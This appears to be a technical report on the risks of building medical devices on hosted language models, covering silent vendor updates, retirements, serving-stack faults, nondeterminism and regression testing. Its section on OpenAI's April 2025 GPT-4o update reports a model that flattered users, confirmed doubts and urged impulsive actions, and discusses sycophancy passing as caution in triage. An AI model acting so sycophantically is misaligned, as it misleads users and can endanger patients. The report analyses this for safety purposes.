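Buying through a reseller also changes the retirement dates. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. Microsoft seems to be retiring gpt-5-2025-08-07 later than OpenAI, since an AI-generated answer on its support site gave 5 February 2027, almost two months after OpenAI's shutdown (Microsoft, 2026). A manufacturer therefore has to follow the notices of the company that serves the model, even if another company trained it.

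### A model withdrawn by government order

A vendor may also be unable to keep its promises. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A device that relied on either model would have been without it for 19 days, even if the manufacturer had pinned the exact version, recorded it correctly and read every retirement notice.

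The models were probably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for both, which suggests it released them on 9 June 2026, three days before the order. If so, hardly any medical devices could have depended on them yet. An order against an older, widely used model would do much more damage.

Anthropic's commitment to give 60 days' notice does not bind the US government. Its list of deprecations has no entry for the June withdrawal, so a manufacturer that monitored only that list would have missed it. The obsolescence procedure under clause 6.1 therefore needs a plan for losing the model without warning and a rule for what to do if it returns. The restored model had the same name, but the manufacturer could not have told from the name whether the serving stack was unchanged, so it would have had to repeat at least some tests.

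### How auditors divide

Assessors disagree about whether a hosted model is acceptable. Oliver Eidel of OpenRegulatory raised the question in November 2025 for a startup whose device would probably fall into class IIa, one of the EU's middle risk classes. After hearing objections from a contact at a notified body, he concluded that companies could not use a hosted model for now. Some auditors who later wrote to him would accept one, while others would reject it for lack of control. These opinions are informal and anonymous, and Eidel openly favors accepting hosted models, so he may not represent the opposing view fairly.

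Auditors who accept hosted models start from the standard itself. IEC 62304 has a SOUP category because manufacturers rely on software whose development they do not control. For example, no maker of a medical app controls how Google develops Android, and Android updates itself on patients' phones whether or not the app's manufacturer is ready. These auditors also argue that models a manufacturer trains or hosts itself tend to perform worse. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of the clinic's messages each day are urgent, and that the hosted model misses 2% of them while the manufacturer's own model misses 6%. The manufacturer's model then misses two more urgent messages every day. A silent update would have to more than triple the hosted model's miss rate before the manufacturer's own model became safer. Neither camp measured the gap for a real device.

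The case against treating a hosted model as an identified software component is stronger than Eidel allows. A manufacturer can refuse a library upgrade and keep the copy it tested, and an abandoned library still computes the same results. When a hosted model is retired, it either stops responding or, as at Google, is replaced by a different model under the old name. Eidel foresaw the problem of early retirement and imagined a model disappearing after about two years. His two examples of safely pinned versions were gpt-5-2025-08-07 and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic retired the second on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI will shut down the first on 11 December, both less than 13 months after the date of his article.

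Requiring full control over the development life cycle still seems too strong, since the standard would hardly need a SOUP category if it required that. It is more reasonable to require that the manufacturer decide when a component of its device changes, as clause 8.2.1 already does for configuration items. Pinning a model version can meet this requirement for the weights, provided that the vendor keeps its promise not to change that version and requests for retired versions fail instead of redirecting to another model. Pinning can't meet the requirement for the serving stack.

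Eidel thinks notified bodies may yet adopt internal guidelines on hosted models. He warns that without them, a manufacturer's chances may depend on which auditor it is assigned.

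## What changes behind an unchanged model name, and how far answers move

A vendor can change a hosted model's answers at several points between the request and the reply, and pinning a snapshot prevents changes at only some of them. The table groups these changes by where they occur and assumes that the vendor keeps its promises about snapshots.

| Where the change occurs | What the vendor does | Does pinning prevent it? |
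|---|---|---|
| Alias | Points the name to a newer model | Yes, until the snapshot retires |
| Weights | Retrains the model and keeps its name | Yes |
| System prompt and default settings | Rewrites the instructions in its own chat or coding product, or changes a default | No, but a device can send its own prompt and settings |
| Safety filter | Changes the separate software that screens requests and answers | No |
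| Numerical precision | Rounds the model's numbers more coarsely, or at different steps | No |
| Routing and hardware | Sends requests to other servers or other chips | No |

A device that calls the programming interface directly sends its own system prompt, so the vendor's edits to its chatbot's prompt don't affect it. Changes to default settings can affect it, and they are easier to overlook. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. If the manufacturer leaves that setting out of its requests, the vendor chooses the value and can change it later.

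If the vendor tightens its safety filter on self-harm content, the clinic's message-flagging app might get a refusal instead of a classification when a patient writes about an overdose. The software can catch this by treating every reply other than "urgent" or "routine" as an alarm.

Numerical precision mainly affects borderline messages. Many servers compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format with no value between 20 and 20.125. If "urgent" scores 20.05 and "routine" scores 20.00, 32-bit arithmetic ranks "urgent" first. In bf16 both scores round to 20, and at temperature zero the verdict depends on how the software breaks ties. A message with scores of 24 and 20 gets the same verdict in both formats.

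### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In April 2024, some customers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a reply published by Simon Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the model file had never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that the company saw nowhere that drift could occur. Sixteen months later, a problem in the servers did make Claude's answers worse.

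Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the serving stack. One was a routing fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors clustered. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

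The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted varied widely by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. A manufacturer that recorded only "Claude Sonnet 4", without the platform, could not have worked out its exposure.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began corrupting some answers. Tokens that should almost never appear received high probabilities, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English text. The fault lasted about three days in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and just over a week in Sonnet 4. A device that checks the form of each reply would have caught most such errors.

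The remaining fault was harder to see because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Before drawing a token, the sampling software discards all but the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. Some steps of the calculation ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could give different tokens the highest score. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for an occasional dropped token. It removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in the approximate method, and the software now sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

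This kind of fault would be especially dangerous in the message-flagging product because it could cause errors on even the clearest emergencies. When a patient describes an obvious heart attack, "urgent" is by far the most probable word. If the software discards that word, it will probably return "routine" instead, a well-formed but wrong reply.

Anthropic took about a month to find and fix the routing fault. It corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public notice of the incident, lists the API among the affected services, so the faults reached products built on Claude as well as Anthropic's own apps.

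Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the problem occurred. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's change in load balancing. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

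The model can correct a wrong word later in a long answer, but the clinic's software reads only a one-word verdict, which leaves no room for a correction.

The clinic's daily count of flagged messages would not have helped much either. At a share of 0.8%, about 8 of its 1,000 daily messages would have gone to the wrong servers. The software usually flags 6% of messages, so even if those servers had flagged nothing, the count would have fallen by only about 0.5 a day. With a share of 16% all day, it would have fallen by about ten.

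InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collects engineers' reactions. On the forum Hacker News, Mike Hearn noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The published test for the compiler fault printed its outputs for a person to judge. Hearn also thought Anthropic relied too heavily on broad evaluations. A medical device manufacturer would recognise the criticism but has no way to make a vendor act on it.

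Anthropic's repair changed the product again by replacing the approximate method with an exact one and moving more of the calculation to 32 bits. Anthropic warned that results might differ slightly near the sampling cut-off and that customers might want to adjust that setting. A manufacturer that verified Sonnet 4 in July therefore had different sampling software by the end of September, under the same model name. The manufacturer would need to assess such changes even when the vendor fixes its mistakes promptly and explains them in public.

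### Updates to ChatGPT and Claude Code

OpenAI's best-known withdrawn update changed the model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly trained version that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, then started restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April.

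Within six days, the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a changed system prompt, and the old model again. A researcher who tested it once that week would have had trouble telling which of these they had tested.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

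In a medical product, sycophancy could look like ordinary caution. A patient writes that their chest pain is "probably just indigestion", and a model that tends to agree with users answers "routine". A general test of medical knowledge might still show no decline.

OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT but does not mention the API. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) state in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that the bias never appeared in the API, but they do not explain how they know. The update probably did not affect devices that called a pinned snapshot. An alias such as chat-latest would pass this kind of update directly from ChatGPT to a device.

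A year later, Anthropic had a similar problem in its programming tool without any change to a model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
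- On 26 March, it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from conversations left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt asking for short answers. A wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

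Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from the added line. The caching bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems users described.

Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A manufacturer that sends its own prompt and settings through the API would have avoided all three changes, while one that built its device on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, would have been exposed. This is a good reason to build a medical device as directly on the API as possible. Doing so would not have helped in 2025, when the faults were in the systems behind the API.

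### Measuring a model from outside

Researchers outside the vendor can observe only the model's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the subject by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. Its best-known result was that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task.

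The prime-number test may have measured how the model tends to answer rather than whether it can identify primes. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same yes-or-no answer scores 50%, even if it has lost no knowledge of arithmetic. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its steps before it answers.

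This criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable seems right, but it gives a device manufacturer no reassurance, because a change in behaviour can harm a patient as easily as a loss of capability. If the model can recognise a heart attack when it reasons first but now answers without reasoning, the clinic's patient still waits two days.

The study compared the March and June models, which OpenAI had released as separate versions, so a customer who pinned one would not have moved to the other by accident. The comparison shows how far an upgrade can shift a model's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about changes behind a pinned name.

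In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of harmful patterns in long chatbot conversations, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025. They compared their results with those that the makers of the SpiralBench test had obtained in mid-August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones. In October it showed about ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. ChatGPT-4o, tested the same way, showed roughly the same balance both times.

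Two different teams ran the tests, but the stable result for ChatGPT-4o makes a general difference in method a less likely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can point the name in question at updated versions, so it behaves like an alias. An ordinary model update may fully explain the change, and pinning might have prevented it. In a device that used that name, the model would have changed from one that mostly did harm in such conversations to one that mostly helped, and a bad update could do the reverse.

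*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes the strongest claim about a pinned model. Its experiments used language models to evaluate agents that adapt to the evaluations, and measured how strongly the evaluator's preferences carried over (the coupling). With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator, the coupling averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

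That conclusion seems too confident. Sampling noise cannot account for the difference, but a broken experiment also tends to produce exactly zero in all eight runs, for example if the software no longer reads the evaluator's replies correctly. A changed serving stack could have altered the format of those replies without any change to the weights. OpenAI has not confirmed an update. The case is still a useful warning, because a small change in format could also turn every result in a device into a default value.

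A change of model or configuration may also leave the answers that matter almost unchanged. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned Claude models in the chat interface every day and also asked them how recent their knowledge was. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days it also wrote and judged somewhat differently, which suggests that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name. Yet its scores for presidential actions, the main subject of the study, did not differ significantly. A model's statements about itself are unreliable evidence, but here a user had no other way to notice the change.

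The effect of such changes depends on how the manufacturer asks for a verdict. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in about 1.35 million requests. Huang varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels independently, which separated a model's judgement from its preference for a particular word, position or kind of verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased when Huang compared a question with its reverse, but the other tests showed a strong preference for the affirmative verdict (0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1).

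Settings also changed these biases. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear bias towards the word "yes" or "no" without reasoning, but a clear bias towards "yes" at low reasoning effort. If a vendor changed the default from no reasoning to low effort, a device that asked the model "Does this patient need same-day care?" might flag more patients, and one that asked "Can this patient wait?" might flag fewer. Huang treats the date the model was served as part of the system being measured, along with the model version and the form of the request.

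### Medical answers at different dates

The most informative clinical study is *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used call transcripts from a Chinese trial of heart imaging. GPT-4 had to determine from each call whether the patient had died, gone to hospital, had surgery or taken medication, and who had supplied the information. Three professionals with experience of such calls set the reference answers. The researchers tested GPT-4 on three dates, using the 321 recordings from one hospital.

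| Date | Agreement with the reference | Sensitivity (share of true "yes" answers found) | Specificity (share of true "no" answers found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

All three measures differed significantly across the dates. Between September 2023 and April 2025, overall agreement hardly changed, but the share of true "yes" answers that GPT-4 missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false alarms fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. A manufacturer that tracked only overall agreement would have missed both changes. If the clinic has 50 urgent messages a day, the same shift would raise the number of missed patients from about two a day to about four. It would also shorten the queue, which staff might welcome.

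Shi and colleagues built a competing model and had an interest in showing that GPT-4 was unstable. They also identify the GPT-4 versions by month without naming snapshots, so the differences could come from moving between declared versions, which pinning prevents. The study therefore can't show how much a pinned GPT-4 would have changed.

Other doctors found that GPT-4 had improved. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, tested it on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. With multiple-choice options, its score rose from 168 correct answers (88.0%) to 179 (93.7%). Without options, it rose from 130 (68.1%) to 156 (81.7%).

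The researchers report a p-value of 1.00 for the test without options, which would mean no evidence of change, but this contradicts their own totals. A net gain of 26 questions gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less no matter how the individual answers changed, so the improvement was very probably real.

The p-value for the multiple-choice test was 0.027. If it came from the exact form of McNemar's test, which compares paired answers, it is consistent with 16 answers changing from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The update would then have broken five previously correct answers even though the total improved. That is a net gain on an exam, but when the model answers patient messages, the 16 corrections don't help a patient who receives one of the five new errors.

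Baskaran and colleagues used the consumer version of ChatGPT and asked each question once. Web browsing was on, and the questions and answers were freely available online, so GPT-4 may have looked some of them up. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gain came from a better model, better searching or both, and that their results may not apply to the API.

Chatbots also changed their advice on treatment. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) presented 12 cases to public chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. One question was whether a 60-year-old woman with a 7 mm thyroid cancer should have surgery or regular monitoring. ChatGPT changed its answer in 4 cases, Copilot in 5 and Gemini in 7.

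Overall agreement with the guidelines rose, from 8 to 10 of the 12 cases for both ChatGPT and Copilot and from 5 to 6 for Gemini. But some answers moved away from the guidelines, and a doctor who had checked a chatbot in 2024 could not have relied on that check in 2025. With only 12 cases and one set of answers per date, chance could explain part of the movement. Gemini had the most changes, but Google had openly replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro between the two dates.

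Moëll and colleagues compared two declared versions of Claude 3.5, from July and October 2024, on medical questions in Swedish. The overall score rose from 69.7% to 75.2%. Most of the gain came from translated questions about research papers, where accuracy rose from 33.1% to 50.3%. The researchers consider these their least reliable questions, because a model that leans towards "yes" scores better on them. In emergency medicine, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, as wrong answers rose from 25 to 43 out of 464. The version with the higher overall score could therefore have been the worse choice for the message-flagging product.

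Much of the medical literature does not allow this kind of comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review that pooled studies of language models in mental health care. The name GPT-4 covered several snapshots during the years the review searched, and most of the original studies did not report their test dates. The pooled result for GPT-4 may therefore not describe any model a clinic could use. A manufacturer that cites such a result as evidence for its device has the same problem, even if it pins its model.

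### Which findings apply to a pinned model

The table sorts the evidence by what the testers or users were calling and by what could have changed.

| Evidence | What people called | What could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 faults | Named models, including through the programming interface | The serving stack, as the vendor confirmed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Weights and system prompt, as the vendor confirmed |
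| Anthropic, 2026 changes | Claude Code and related products | Settings, system prompt and conversation handling, as the vendor confirmed |
| Chen and colleagues; Moëll and colleagues | Declared versions | Mainly the weights |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | A movable name in the programming interface | Probably the weights; also the serving stack or the test |
| *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* | A pinned snapshot | The serving stack, the weights or the test |
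| Baskaran and colleagues; Effraimidis and colleagues | Consumer chatbots | Any part of the product, including web search |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4, identified by month | Possibly the declared version |

None of the clinical studies documents a silent update to a pinned model in a working medical product. To do so, a team would have to send the same cases to one snapshot through the API for months, repeat them often enough to rule out chance, and ideally get the vendor to confirm what it had changed. Few researchers outside a manufacturer have a reason to fund such a study.

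The best evidence that a pinned model can give worse answers is Anthropic's own account of 2025. It shows that such changes happen and can last for weeks, but it contains no medical test results. The clinical studies show that medical answers can shift by several percentage points, and that missed cases can rise while the overall result stays steady, but pinning would have prevented most of the changes they studied. It is unknown how many patients a silent change to the serving stack would affect.

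## Why a regression suite built for deterministic software can miss the change

If the manufacturer of the message-flagging app suspects a silent update, rerunning the tests that the product passed eight months ago may not reveal whether the model has changed. Tests designed for ordinary code can fail even without an update, and they can also pass after one.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and a well-defined oracle, a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. With both, a programmer can run each test case once, compare the output with one exact expected result, and choose which cases to repeat by tracing which code changed. This works for the app's temperature rule, but not reliably for the model's verdict.

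### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the serving software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces most of this variation to how servers group requests.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1,230 and round the result, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two fours first, it would get 8, and the total of 1,238 would round to 1,240. A language model computes a token's score from a very large number of such additions.

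The same model on the same software can give a patient's message slightly different scores at 9 a.m. and at 3 a.m., mainly because the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A batch is the group of requests, often from different customers, that a server processes together. The software may split up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. Parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order were once a common explanation, but they are not the main cause, since the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gave identical results every time.

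Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the company replaced the calculations whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

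The repair slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the better of two repaired versions. Only whoever runs the server can decide whether to accept the slowdown, so a manufacturer that uses a hosted model has to accept its vendor's decision.

These small differences are unlikely to change a one-word verdict. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes the variation left at temperature zero as limited to the few items where a model gives two options almost equal probability. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an early difference can grow as it writes.

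*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature of zero without an error, but the setting has no effect. Given two identical requests, the model reached the same correct answer but worded the steps differently. A test record that lists "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that had no effect.

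### How much hosted models vary

Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*. They asked four hosted models to identify missing drugs for 100 invented kidney patients, running each case three times at temperature zero. Grok 4.1 Fast identified the same gaps all three times in 89% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 82%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81% and DeepSeek R1 in 60%. In five cases, DeepSeek R1 gave three different answers.

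All 1,200 requests went out on one day, so a model update is unlikely to explain the variation. The researchers also checked which company served each request and ruled out switching between providers. However, they deliberately included 20 cases that the guidelines do not settle, and models may vary less when the right answer is clearer.

Two models can be equally accurate without being equally stable. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict whether students would screen positive for depression, based on other questionnaires. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each with its best prompt, scored almost the same on one group of students (0.732 and 0.730 on a scale up to 1). The researchers then ran each model ten times on each of 2,258 other students at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-5.4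 mini changed its label or returned an unusable answer at least once for 23.6% of them, compared with 1.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Lowering the temperature to zero did not clearly fix GPT-5.4 mini's instability.

How much results vary between runs also depends on the product's design. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a medical triage system, the closest of these to the message-flagging app, and reports results from ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. A comparison method that searched the web changed its prediction between runs in 13 scenarios. ALLMTS, which bases its decisions on guidelines, matched the reference urgency on every run in 47 scenarios. It got the other three right on some runs and wrong on others, so a single pass through all 50 could have contained anywhere from zero to three errors.

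Free text varies even more, at least in its wording. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or roughly five to seven wordings per prompt. The measure counts harmless rephrasing as a difference, so it is weak evidence that the meaning changed. An exact comparison with a stored answer would also fail on harmless rephrasing. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) raises this doubt about tools such as Selenium, which check that a website still behaves as before.

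### Exact matching when nothing has changed

The message-flagging app asks for one word, so it can at least compare verdicts exactly. Suppose the manufacturer has 200 independent test cases and the unchanged model gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance that it passes all 200 in one run is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%. A manufacturer that ran the suite every morning would see it fail on about 98 mornings out of 100 with nothing wrong. Real cases are not equally difficult, which makes a clean run rarer still. If 192 cases always pass and eight borderline ones pass half the time, the average is still 98%, but the chance of a clean run is only 0.4%.

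A test that almost always fails is unusable, so teams loosen the criterion. If the manufacturer allows up to eight failures, the unchanged model passes 98% of the time, but a model that fails on 4% of cases instead of 2% still passes 59% of the time. A limit on total failures also doesn't account for their severity, so a run with eight missed heart attacks passes while a run with nine needless flags fails.

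Some teams might repeat a failed case and accept it if any of three attempts succeeds. A message that the model misses half the time would then pass 87.5% of the time. In the clinic, the software sends each patient's message to the model only once, so the model would still miss that message half the time.

### Rare errors and a single run

An update may also introduce an error that is rare but dangerous. Suppose that after a silent update the model misses urgent messages that it used to catch, and that these make up 0.5% of all messages. At 1,000 messages a day, five patients a day would wait when they should not. The chance that one run of 200 randomly chosen messages contains none of these errors is

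0.995^200 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the manufacturer needs about 598 messages. Comparing the error rates of two versions takes a separate calculation and usually more cases.

Even a run of 200 cases without errors can rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1.5%, about 5% of such runs would still show no errors. At this clinic, that rate would mean errors in 15 messages a day.

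The manufacturer can catch the problem with far fewer test messages if it chooses urgent ones. About 50 of the clinic's 1,000 daily messages are urgent, so 200 random messages contain only about ten urgent ones. Five missed messages a day are 10% of the urgent messages, so 29 urgent test messages would give a 95% chance of catching the problem. The suite also needs routine messages, because urgent messages alone would not detect a rise in false alarms.

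Running the same 200 cases three times shows how stable each verdict is, which a single run can't do, but it tests no more inputs than running them once. If the update changes only how the model handles heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion, and no test message describes one that way, more repeats won't detect the change.

### Negative flips behind an unchanged average

Many teams judge a model by its accuracy over the whole suite, which is usually much steadier than the individual answers. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, ran the same 1,540 questions through GPT-4o mini six times at temperature zero. The best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. That range doesn't show how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses cancel out.

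Gains and losses can also cancel out after an update. In the invented results below, the old and new models each get 920 of 1,000 cases right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 40 |

Accuracy is 92% for both models. The 40 cases in the top right are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If those are urgent messages that the new model misses, and the 40 gains are needless flags that it no longer raises, the product has become much more dangerous although its accuracy is unchanged.

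Research on negative flips began with image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as

negative flip rate = negative flips / all cases

which is 4% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) applied the measure to language processing and also divided it by the new model's error rate. In this example, 4% divided by 8% is 50%, so half of the new model's errors are ones that the old model did not make. By 2026, researchers were using negative flips to measure the effects of language model updates, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

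The same paper describes ways to reduce them, such as training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model's predictions and choosing between old and new case by case. A vendor could do any of these, but a manufacturer cannot retrain a hosted model and no longer has access to the old model after a silent update.

Some negative flips appear even when nothing has changed. If 1,000 cases each pass 98% of the time, two runs of the same model will produce about 20 cases that pass the first time and fail the second. The manufacturer has to know this baseline before it can interpret a count of 40 flips, and can measure it only by running the unchanged model more than once.

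A manufacturer should make those runs before any change. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* could not repeat 192 cases at a second temperature because the two pinned Claude versions it had used were no longer available. A silent update can remove the old behaviour without even a retirement notice, so the manufacturer should store the answers from several runs when it releases its product.

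### Evidence from updates to GPT-3.5

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) is an early paper on adapting regression testing to hosted language models. It compares five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, treating each of the ten possible pairs as an update. Each model labelled online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts.

Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update and prompt. Individual predictions went from right to wrong 10.9% of the time. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still made at least one previously correct answer wrong in 87.9% of cases.

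Accuracy was also a poor measure on one of the two datasets. Only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than the 93.8% scored by the best combination of model and prompt. The clinic's messages have a similar balance, so software that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time.

The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. On that dataset, moving from the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo to the June version lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also contained two examples. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the vendor's benchmarks or another customer's tests, which use different prompts.

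Ma and colleagues recommended grouping similar test cases into what they call slices, and failing a test only when the result for a slice moves past a set threshold. They also recommended tracking the prompt version along with the model version. Their models are now obsolete, and their task was not medical. They also appear to have compared single runs, so ordinary run-to-run variation may account for some of the 10.9%. However, the problem they identified does not depend on those particular models. A team can neither require every answer to stay the same nor trust the average.

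### Choosing which cases to repeat

After a silent update, the manufacturer has no changed code to guide its choice of tests. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that it would be a mistake to concentrate them on borderline messages, even though run-to-run variation mostly affects those messages. Ma and colleagues estimated how confident the models were by asking each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model had given the same answer all 20 times. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also reports that, after an update, image classifiers can get inputs wrong that they previously classified correctly and confidently.

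An update can therefore cause failures even on clear-cut messages. If a plain description of a heart attack passed every run for eight months and now fails twice, that is much stronger evidence of a change than a borderline message whose result flips. A suite should include both clear-cut and borderline messages, and the manufacturer needs a record of how stable each one's results were.

Regressions also tend to be unevenly distributed. In the software discussions, toxic ones made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the regressions. Severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the regressions among them. Ma and colleagues could detect this pattern only because earlier researchers had labelled the discussions by severity and topic.

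The manufacturer could label its test messages by symptom, language and length, and check each group separately. With 200 cases, though, some groups would be tiny. If ten messages in Spanish all pass, the true error rate for Spanish could still be about 26%. Errors in a group that nobody labeled would remain hidden in the total.

### Drift hidden by an overall score and by reasoning

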